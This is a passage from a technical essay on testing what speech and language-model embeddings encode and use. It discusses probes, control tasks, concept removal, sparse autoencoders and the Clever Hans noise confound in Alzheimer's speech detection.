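The median was highest for energy measures such as loudness, followed by frequency, spectral and temporal measures. Dixit and colleagues hypothesize that the embeddings use energy information to recognise emotion. They caution that their method estimates which information the embeddings encode, and that this may not be the most important information for the classifier, which might use something outside eGeMAPS.

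The name "information increase" is misleading, because the top dimensions are a subset of all dimensions and cannot contain more information than the full set. If they give a smaller error, the regression did better with fewer inputs. The second factor is also higher for measures that are easy to predict. If the error for loudness is 0.5 standard deviations with either set of dimensions, loudness scores 2. A measure with an error of 0.8 in both cases scores only 1.25, although neither measure is better represented in the top dimensions than in the full set.

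The analysis lacks a comparison with random subsets of the same size. For anger in one of the collections, the top set has 20 dimensions. One could draw 1,000 random sets of 20, repeat the regressions for each, and see how often energy comes first. If it usually does, the order is a general property of WavLM and reveals little about anger. Energy had the highest median for every emotion, which hints at this. When Dixit and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the acoustic measures, the most important category varied by emotion. It was energy for anger and temporal measures for disgust.

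If the dimensions that help to detect anger predicted loudness better than random subsets of dimensions do, that would still not show that the classifier uses loudness. Actors tend to shout when they play anger, so these dimensions will probably predict loudness even if the classifier responds to some other quality of a raised voice.

Nguyen and colleagues' study of speech after oral cancer has a similar gap. Their correlations, computed with a form of canonical correlation analysis, do not involve the intelligibility score, so they would stay the same if everything after the speech network were replaced with random weights.

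The layer-by-layer results give another reason for caution. All the correlations with the acoustic measures fell in the last layer, which is closest to the score. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this layer may encode phonetic or linguistic information that eGeMAPS misses. If so, that information could affect the score more than anything they measured.

They also note that voice quality should correlate less in these patients, whose cancer did not involve the larynx. A low correlation would be evidence about the model only if the correlation were higher in a comparable model for patients with laryngeal disease, because measures of voice quality such as jitter and shimmer may be hard to recover from any speech embedding.

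### Control tasks

A probe can succeed because it has learned something by itself, even if the embedding does not represent the concept in a useful way. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a check for this. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. These labels mean nothing, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. The check compares the two results:

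selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes were more selective at identifying parts of speech than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Probes trained on a random representation were about as accurate as those trained on one layer of a trained language model, but much less selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that pure memorisation is the best strategy for the control task but a poor one for real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label.

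One response is to design the control around the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to distinguish successful from failed internal states of language models. Success rates depended on a state's position in the text, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than the control probes, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. In clinical speech, the main concern is often that the probe recognizes the speaker, so the control would assign each speaker a random diagnosis.

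Control tasks make claims about encoding more reliable, but they do not involve the detector's output, so they cannot show use.

### Removing a concept and measuring the damage

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept from the embedding and checking whether the model gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this test to BERT's ability to predict words. They removed each concept by iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the directions the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until the probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.

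One of the concepts was whether a word begins a phrase. A probe detected this with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But after the concept was removed, BERT still predicted 94.2% of words correctly, up from 94.0%. The embedding encoded a concept that the rest of the model apparently did not need.

In that experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked it, removing the same concept lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 0.3 points. Whether a model uses a concept can therefore depend on the task.

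Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between how well a probe detected a concept and how much removing that concept reduced the model's performance. They tested only six concepts, so they could have missed quite a strong correlation.

### How removal can damage too much

INLP often removes far more than the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the experiment with two methods that remove less, LEACE (described earlier) and mean projection. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average embedding and the average for the rest. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

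| Concept removed | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical role | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical role | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
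| Part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

The gentler methods show that BERT uses grammatical roles, since removing them lowers its performance by 7 to 15 points. Removing them with INLP lowers it by 85 points, leaving BERT able to predict almost nothing. But removing random directions did even more damage, so the 85-point drop doesn't show how much BERT depends on grammatical roles. This damage is unsurprising given that the embeddings have only 768 dimensions.

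Even a precise method of removing a concept also removes whatever goes together with it. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of their training photographs of blond people and to almost none of the others. They also added a white box that often appeared with the timestamp. The classifier learned to rely on the timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction helped slightly on photographs with timestamps but significantly reduced accuracy on clean ones. After the adjusted direction was removed instead, the classifier did well on both.

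Elazar and colleagues check for such side effects by giving the model the correct labels for the removed concept and retraining its last step. If performance recovers, losing the concept probably caused the drop. For grammatical roles, performance recovered only to 74%, so INLP must have destroyed other information as well.

### How removal can miss a real dependence

Removing too little leads to the opposite mistake. Many researchers delete only the direction that a probe found, and conclude from a small drop in performance that the model doesn't use the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this inference fails, using the example of an embedding that contains the same quantity twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first dimension, deleting it leaves (0, y). The probe no longer works, but y is still in the second dimension, and a model that uses that dimension will perform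 as well as before.

Jiang tested small networks on artificial tasks, such as keeping track of whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. On two of the tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance after the deletion. Jiang then removed further directions until new probes failed or 100 directions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and network type, the networks then lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance, compared with at most 4% when as many random directions were removed. So the networks depended heavily on information that the first test had suggested they didn't need.

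One network still solved its task after new probes had dropped to chance. It may have kept the information in a form that linear probes can't detect, or it may have used a redundant pathway, a separate route through the network that produces the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the philosophical term "overdetermination" for when several causes are each sufficient for the same result. Networks often have backup pathways that compensate when a researcher disables another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore warns that a model may use information even if removing it doesn't change performance.

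Overdetermination can arise even in the imagined detector, which has only one step between embedding and score. Suppose it returns "ill" for any score above 1, and hesitation and slow articulation each contribute 2 to a patient's total score of 4. Removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged, so each seems to be unused. But the score falls from 4 to 2, and removing both would change the verdict. The developers should therefore measure the score as well as the verdict, and try removing related concepts together.

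Researchers should also keep the detector's weights fixed when they remove a concept from its embedding. If they remove hesitation, retrain the head and still get an AUROC of 0.90, they have learned that a detector could work without using hesitation, but the original detector may still have relied on it.

### Changing only one thing in the input

The most direct test changes the input instead of the embedding. Erogullari and colleagues put a timestamp on every test photograph, and the original classifier's accuracy fell sharply. This showed that the classifier used the timestamp, and they didn't have to find a direction for it in the embedding. For text, the equivalent is a paraphrase that changes one feature.

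To test for hesitation, the developers could lengthen the pauses in a recording. Because the imagined detector averages over time, one can estimate what will happen. Let s be the original score, s₀ the score of the inserted silence by itself, and q the share of the new recording that the inserted silence takes up. If the network handled each moment separately (in fact, it also takes the surrounding sound into account), the new score would be

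s′ = (1 − q)s + q·s₀

So adding silence pulls the score towards s₀. If s₀ is 1 and q is 0.2, a healthy speaker's score rises from −1 to −0.6, but a patient's falls from 3 to 2.6. "More hesitation means a higher score" would then be true only of speakers whose scores start below s₀.

The result also depends on the kind of silence inserted. If digital silence scores 1 but the hum of the clinic's room scores −2, the same pause raises the healthy speaker's score to −0.6 with digital silence and lowers it to −1.2 with room hum. The developers should try both, and should also add the same amount of ordinary speech to other copies to check that the detector isn't just responding to length.

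Edited recordings have their own weakness, since a spliced pause is not quite like a natural one. A person searching for a word also stretches syllables and says "um", and the detector may respond to those. Testing the detector with spliced pauses can therefore show how it responds to pauses, but not whether it responds to hesitation more broadly.

The edited copies can also show what dimension 417 contributes. For each recording, the developers subtract the original embedding from the edited one to get the change Δh. The speaker's age, voice and microphone are the same in both versions, so Δh is largely free of the correlations that distort directions made from different people. The change in the score is

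w·Δh = w₁Δh₁ + w₂Δh₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄Δh₁₀₂₄

The term w₄₁₇Δh₄₁₇ is dimension 417's contribution to the change in the detector's score. If this term is large but the other terms cancel it, the dimension responds to pauses but the score stays the same.

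## Features found by sparse autoencoders and named by a language model

So far, the developers of the imagined detector have started with a concept, hesitation, and searched the embedding for it. This can't reveal a signal that nobody thought of, such as a nurse's voice in the background. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each embedding as a few active features from a large dictionary, without using labels or a concept chosen in advance, and a language model then describes what each feature responds to. But nobody has chosen examples that separate the described concept from whatever accompanies it, so it is harder to tell which one the feature carries.

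### More concepts than dimensions

The rotation argument leaves open the possibility that some better set of axes would have one concept per axis. According to the superposition hypothesis, no such set exists, because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

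where each f is the direction for one feature, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and most of the amounts a are zero for any given input.

Two dimensions can hold three concepts in this way if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text that contains only the first concept has the embedding (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so treating negative values as zero recovers the right answer. But a text with all three concepts has the embedding (0, 0), and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur at once. This is plausible for language, because a sentence touches on very few of the possible topics.

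No single label fits the first dimension in this example. It is positive for the first concept, and a value of −0.5 could mean either of the other two. Researchers call such a dimension polysemantic. ICA can't separate the concepts either, because it finds at most as many axes as there are dimensions.

### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes one number per feature, called its activation, and sets negative values to zero:

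z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

The decoder gives each feature a direction, multiplies it by the feature's activation and adds up the results to reconstruct the embedding:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b_dec

Training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. In the example with three concepts, an SAE could reconstruct f₂ from features along the ordinary axes, but their activations would add up to 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. A feature along f₂ needs an activation of only 1. The penalty therefore favours directions that occur in the data. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

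A feature's encoder weights help determine when it is active, and its decoder direction describes how the reconstruction changes when its activation rises. Their roles are similar to those of the filter and the pattern, respectively.

In practice, SAE dictionaries are large. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose embeddings have 2,304 dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and about 160 were active at a time in their main comparison.

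### Having a language model write the names

Nobody can label 73,728 features by hand. Korznikov and colleagues used a common automatic procedure on a random sample of 200 features per SAE:

1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Have a language model write a short description of what they have in common, such as "math expressions".
3. Put together 100 test passages, 50 that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't.
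4. Give the description to a second copy of the language model and have it predict which passages activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 0.5. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific papers, also scored its labels by how well they predicted activations on unseen text. Testing the description on new passages is better than trusting one's impression of the top examples.

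### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Before SAEs were in wide use, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly such an impression can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they studied single dimensions of BERT's final layer, which they called neurons, using embeddings of 624,712 sentences from four collections. The Quora questions with the highest values for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the top sentences from novels, characters pulled out documents, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

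Other neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 distinct themes each across the four collections. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a theme for 20 of 25 neurons, but also for 27 of 33 randomly chosen directions. They agreed on a theme for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the embedding space. The four collections occupy separate regions, and sentences close together tend to be alike. The top sentences in any direction often come from one small neighbourhood at the edge of a collection's region, so they share a theme even if the direction has no general meaning. The annotators also contributed, with one reporting an average of 0.56 themes per direction and another 1.6.

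Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Within a single collection, roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the neuron's value rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

The reading of dimension 417 is open to the same doubt, because the developers listened to the top twenty recordings from one collection. Scoring a description on new passages doesn't remove the doubt if those passages come from the same collection. A label such as "questions about songs" could score well on Quora and still be wrong about what the neuron does on other text.

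### What a high naming score leaves open

Even within one collection, it is easy to read too much into the score, because half of the test passages activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of ordinary passages, and its description correctly classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, for a score of 0.90. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the description fits 9 of the 10 that activate the feature, but also 99 of the 990 that don't. Only 9 of the 108 passages that fit the description, or about 8%, activate the feature.

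A description can also score well if it names a property that often occurs with the one the feature responds to. In the earlier example of hesitation and age, half the speakers are hesitant, and 80% of the hesitant speakers are old, compared with 20% of the fluent ones. Suppose a feature responds only to old voices, but the language model describes it as "hesitant speech". Of the recordings that activate the feature, 80% are hesitant, and of those that don't, 80% are fluent, so the false description scores 0.80. It would score 0.50 in a collection where age and hesitation were unrelated.

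For text, paraphrases offer another check, since a feature that tracks a meaning should stay active when only the wording changes. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often features stayed active after a paraphrase. Common features nearly always did. For rare features, the rate fell from 65% to 58.5% as the SAEs grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and kept more of them active at a time.

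A further experiment varied the dictionary size and the number of active features separately. Dictionary size made little difference to the survival rate, but raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered it from 64.5% to 49.7%, although it also improved the reconstruction. A TopK SAE keeps only the highest-scoring features, and many rare ones score just high enough to be kept, so a small change in the embedding can switch them off. Some rare features may track wording rather than meaning, and a paraphrase should switch those off, but the analyst then has to state in the description that they track wording.

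### SAEs that miss the true features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the features that a network actually has. Nobody knows what those are for a real network, so they first built artificial embeddings. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each embedding from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with room for exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, and compared every true direction with the nearest learned one.

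In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the embeddings, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common. With the frequencies used in the test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the embeddings while missing most of the true features.

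Unequal frequencies are only part of the explanation. When all 3,200 features were equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them found only 3 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9% of the features when they were equally common and 43% when they weren't. The embeddings therefore contained enough information to identify nearly all the features, at least when they were equally common, but the other designs did not use it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features allows fewer alternative solutions.

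### SAEs with random parts

For real embeddings, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma with a kind of null model, versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. Besides the naming score, they used two common tests of whether features match concepts. The probing test predicts a concept, such as sentiment or programming language, from the single most relevant feature. The editing test swaps feature activations to change one fact and leave others alone, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but keep French as the city's language.

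The table gives the results for one design, with 160 active features:

| | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random | Decoder random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Fully training an SAE helps, but often by surprisingly little. Korznikov and colleagues report that partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability (the naming score), against 0.90 for fully trained ones, with 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures use the best partly random baseline for each measure. The 0.69 comes from the SAE with a random decoder and the 0.73 from the one whose decoder stayed near random, and no single baseline matched full training on all three measures. Across three layers in two language models, full training was significantly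 better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The naming result is less damaging than it sounds. The naming score measures only when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the SAE that came close to 0.90 had a trained encoder. The SAE with a random encoder is the fairer null model for naming, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still a lot of describable features from random weights. Their themes come from the embeddings, as they do for the random directions in BERT.

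The "near random" decoder directions could also move somewhat during training. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Korznikov and colleagues therefore tried a stricter minimum of 0.95, which allows only 0.31. The probing score fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68, so this movement explains only a small part of the result.

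These experiments show that good scores are not enough to conclude that an SAE has found a network's own features. They don't show that SAE features are meaningless or that their descriptions are false. A description can be accurate about when a feature is active even if the feature is arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

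They also suggest that TopK's success on artificial embeddings doesn't carry over to real ones, because partly random TopK SAEs also came close to trained ones on Gemma. This doesn't follow, because if these measures can't tell whether an SAE has recovered the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to recover them.

### Whether the same features come back

If an SAE finds something real, a second SAE should find it too. Paulo and Belrose found substantially different features in SAEs that differed only in their random seed, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE,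 with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

For one SAE design, versions trained on less data were compared with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a close match was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. The reconstructions became similar with far fewer tokens than the features did. Weaker matches can be unrelated in meaning. The closest counterpart of a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, was a feature for mathematical expressions, code and lists.

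Even the 29% figure may overstate the agreement between the two dictionaries. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random values. A shared start could account for some of the agreement, because Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay close to their starting values early in training, even after the loss has levelled off.

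Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature how likely a similar one was to appear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but as groups they reflected structure that did reappear across SAEs. This is the rotation problem on a smaller scale, because each SAE finds the same small space but describes it with different axes.

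In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gave a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every embedding is a sparse sum of "atomic" features, as in the superposition hypothesis. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) too small to represent all of these features will approximately recover the most common ones. A larger SAE should keep those and add rarer ones.

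Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. A single word for "sidewalk-tree" would be efficient until the person had to describe a tree somewhere else. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would then work better. The argument depends on trees sometimes appearing without sidewalks, and Peng and colleagues note that no dictionary could separate two features that always occurred together. In recordings where every hesitant speaker was old and every fluent one young, no SAE could separate hesitation from age.

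They tested the theory on two text-embedding models, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26–59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results are evidence against the common view that features simply split into narrower ones as an SAE grows.

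They are also compatible with most of the less encouraging findings. The theory predicts that SAEs recover common features first, as three of the four designs did in the artificial test. 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. An analyst who picks an interesting feature from a large SAE therefore can't assume it is stable, and should train a second SAE to check.

### Structure in the data or in the model

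The network may not use a feature even if every SAE finds it. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which decompose the embeddings of one layer in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model". The embeddings reflect patterns in the data whether or not later layers use those patterns, and the SAE has no information about those layers. Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights.

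An example adapted from the post shows how an SAE can learn features that differ from those the model uses. Suppose again that hesitation moves the embedding by (1, 0) and old age by (0, 1), but that the detector has the weights (1, 0), so it uses only hesitation. An old, hesitant speaker has the embedding (1, 1). Separate features for hesitation and age would need activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature for "old and hesitant" needs only 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The analyst then finds that a feature described as "elderly people searching for words" raises the score, and may wrongly report that the detector uses age.

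How often an SAE gives a combination of properties its own feature depends on the size of its dictionary. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, too many for a small dictionary to include them all. But it may have room for the common ones, such as "old and hesitant" in a clinical collection.

One reply is that analysts can check whether the model uses a feature. For a linear detector, this takes only arithmetic, because the score splits into one contribution per feature:

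w·h + b = z₁(w·d₁) + … + zₘ(w·dₘ) + w·(h − ĥ) + constant

The term w·(h − ĥ) is the part of the score that comes from what the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it can be large even when the reconstruction explains most of the variance. In the earlier example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, let s have variance 1 and d variance 9. The reconstruction (d, d) explains 95% of the variance. But the detector's weights are (1, −1), so its score is s, which the reconstruction leaves out entirely. Developers should calculate this term before interpreting the features.

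In deeper networks, analysts test a feature by editing it and observing the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns that such an edit can change the behaviour as intended and still mislead analysts about how the model normally produces it. Editing the input, as with the spliced pauses, avoids this problem.

### Features as hypotheses

Many of these objections matter less if the feature is used only to suggest ideas. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use SAEs this way in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, for example to find out what makes people click on a headline. They train an SAE on the headlines' embeddings, use an L1-penalised regression to select features that predict clicks, and have a language model describe those features. Each description gives a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise or shock get more clicks".

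Anyone can test that hypothesis by reading headlines and counting clicks, without the SAE. The test doesn't depend on whether the feature was one of the network's own or whether another SAE would have found it. Across headlines, congressional speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. At the 5% level, about 3 of 60 would be expected to be significant by chance.

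Movva and colleagues also prove how much can go wrong in the naming step. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without some property. Then

|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − r) / q

Here r is the share of texts matching the description that activate the feature, or the share of activating texts that match the description, whichever is lower. Similarly, q is the lower of the share of texts that don't match the description and the share that don't activate the feature. If r and q are both 0.9, the bound is 0.11, so if the feature's difference is 0.30, the description's is at least 0.19. For the description that scored 0.90 although only 8% of matching passages activated the feature, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing, so the description has to be tested on fresh data.

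Their hypotheses are about texts and readers, not how a model works. To study a detector, an analyst would use its score as the outcome in place of clicks. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present a tool that relates features to a text classifier's predictions and errors and lets users test whether their own text activates a feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the technique to detectors of AI-written text. If the analyst already suspects a confound, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) offers a way to account for it when selecting features. For the Alzheimer's detector, this would mean looking for features that predict the score among speakers of the same age.

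SAEs are most useful when the analyst doesn't know what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that SAEs have mostly given disappointing results on tasks that start from a known concept. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's embeddings. The developers don't need an SAE to test for hesitation, because they already have a name for it and can test it with edited recordings. But an SAE might find a feature that a language model able to process audio describes as "a second voice asking questions". The developers could then cut the nurse's voice from the recordings and see whether the scores change.

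## Correct readings of the wrong signal: recording noise and file formats

Even if the developers have shown that their detector uses a certain signal, and have described that signal accurately, they still don't know that it comes from Alzheimer's disease. If a hospital recorded its patients in one room and its healthy volunteers in another, the hum of the room could separate the two groups better than any symptom. Examining the detector can't rule this out, because the fault lies in the recordings.

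### A diagnosis from silence

This seems to have happened in the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease. Participants describe a drawing called "Cookie Theft" to an interviewer. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, counted 543 papers that cite the corpus. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.)

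Like the imagined detector, theirs had a linear layer on top of time-averaged wav2vec 2.0 embeddings, but they also fine-tuned the network. They used one recording from each of 168 patients and 99 controls. The detector was 97.2% accurate using the first 35 seconds of each recording. The same method reached only 78–81% on three other collections. One consists of Mandarin speakers doing the same task. The other two, ADReSS and ADReSSo, are selections of Pitt recordings made for research competitions, whose organisers had removed noise and evened out the volume. The gap made Liu and colleagues suspect that something other than speech was helping the detector.

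They then trained a detector only on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It identified the participant's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy. The same experiment on the Mandarin recordings gave 64.1%, where always answering "healthy" would give about 59%. This makes it less likely that the first result came from interviewers speaking differently to patients.

Finally, they cut out all the speech, joined the remaining silences end to end, and trained a detector on those. It was 98.9% accurate. The table gives the accuracies in per cent:

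| Training and test material | Pitt | Pitt, noise removed | Mandarin | Mandarin, noise removed | ADReSS | ADReSSo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recordings | 97.2 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 77.7 |
| Participant's speech | 90.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 74.8 | – | – |
| Silences | 98.9 | 63.1 | 57.3 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

Liu and colleagues removed noise with a program that estimates the background level in each frequency band and mutes anything below it. They also adjusted the volume. Accuracy on the Pitt silences then fell to 63.1%, which is no better than always answering "ill" if the silences came from the same mix of people (168 of 267 is 63%). The Mandarin results hardly changed, so the cleaning does not seem to destroy signs of illness.

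The experiment changed noise and volume together, so it can't separate their effects or identify what differed between the patients' and controls' recordings. But the cue is easy to detect, even without wav2vec 2.0. A classifier given standard acoustic measures of the silences reached 87.6% on Pitt and 55.5% on the Mandarin recordings.

The cue also took up very little of the embedding. After fine-tuning the network on the silences, Liu and colleagues reduced its 1,024 dimensions to five principal components, and classifiers were still 98–99% accurate. That accuracy may be too high, since the fine-tuning used the same set of silences. Even so, anyone looking for clinical meaning in those five components would have been interpreting background noise.

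### How "pauses" could have seemed confirmed

Background noise is easiest to hear when nobody is speaking, so a dimension that responds to noise can look like one that tracks pauses. Suppose dimension 417 responds to hum, but only between words. Let n be the level of the hum, which is 1 in patients' recordings and 0.5 in controls'. Let q be the share of time that is silent, which averages 0.4 in both groups with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaged over the recording, the dimension's value is

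h₄₁₇ = q × n

This value correlates at 0.59 with the share of silence, almost exactly what the developers found. If q follows a bell curve, the dimension also separates patients from controls with an AUROC of 0.96, even though the two groups are silent equally often. The highest values come from patients who pause a lot, so developers who play the top twenty recordings will hear people searching for words.

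More careful tests would support this reading. The correlation is too strong to be due to chance. The dimension isn't a suppressor, because it averages 0.4 in patients and 0.2 in controls. If the developers lengthen the pauses in a typical patient's recording with its own room noise, until the added noise makes up a fifth of the recording, the dimension's value rises from 0.40 to 0.52 and the score rises too. So it is true that the detector responds to pauses, but wrong to infer that it recognizes patients because they pause more.

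Filling the added pauses with pure digital silence would lower the value to 0.32, the first hint of a problem. Liu and colleagues' test is more decisive. In a recording made up entirely of silence, q is 1 for everyone and the lengths of the original pauses are gone. The dimension's value is then n, which separates the two groups perfectly.

### What noise removal costs

Removing noise from the recordings, the obvious remedy, can make a detector perform worse on another corpus. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, point out that the Pitt corpus circulates in two versions, the original and one with the noise removed, and that studies often don't distinguish between them. They trained detectors on each version and tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate collection of 56 recordings of people describing the same drawing. The detector trained on the original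 recordings did best, with an F1 score of 0.74 averaged over patients and controls. Cleaning the training and test recordings in the same way worked better than cleaning only the training recordings, but not as well as training on the originals.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. If the detectors had relied mainly on noise specific to the Pitt corpus, those trained on the original version should have done badly on the Lu corpus. They should also have had a large advantage when tested on Pitt itself, yet the two versions gave similar scores there. The Lu corpus is small, so its results are uncertain by about six percentage points, but that doesn't explain the similar scores on Pitt.

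A possible explanation is that Sun and colleagues kept the pretrained speech network fixed, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs. *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022) gives some support for this. It examines recordings of dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control. A detector with a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 classified 98% of speakers correctly using only the stretches without speech in UA-Speech, a collection with 15 patients and 13 controls. A detector with a fixed network classified 58% correctly, but it reached only 55% on the speech itself. It may have been a poor detector, in which case its failure on noise shows little about what the embeddings contain. The imagined detector also keeps its network fixed, so the danger may be smaller than for Liu and colleagues' version, but its developers would have to check.

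### Five more collections of patients' speech

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same fault in five other collections. They trained classifiers on full recordings, on the first second of each recording, and on the parts that a speech-detection program marked as silence. The table gives F1 scores with wav2vec 2.0 embeddings. The numbers of test speakers are approximate because the test set contained about a fifth of each collection's speakers.

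| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Test speakers | Full recordings | Silence | Silence, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 3 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 55 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 26 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
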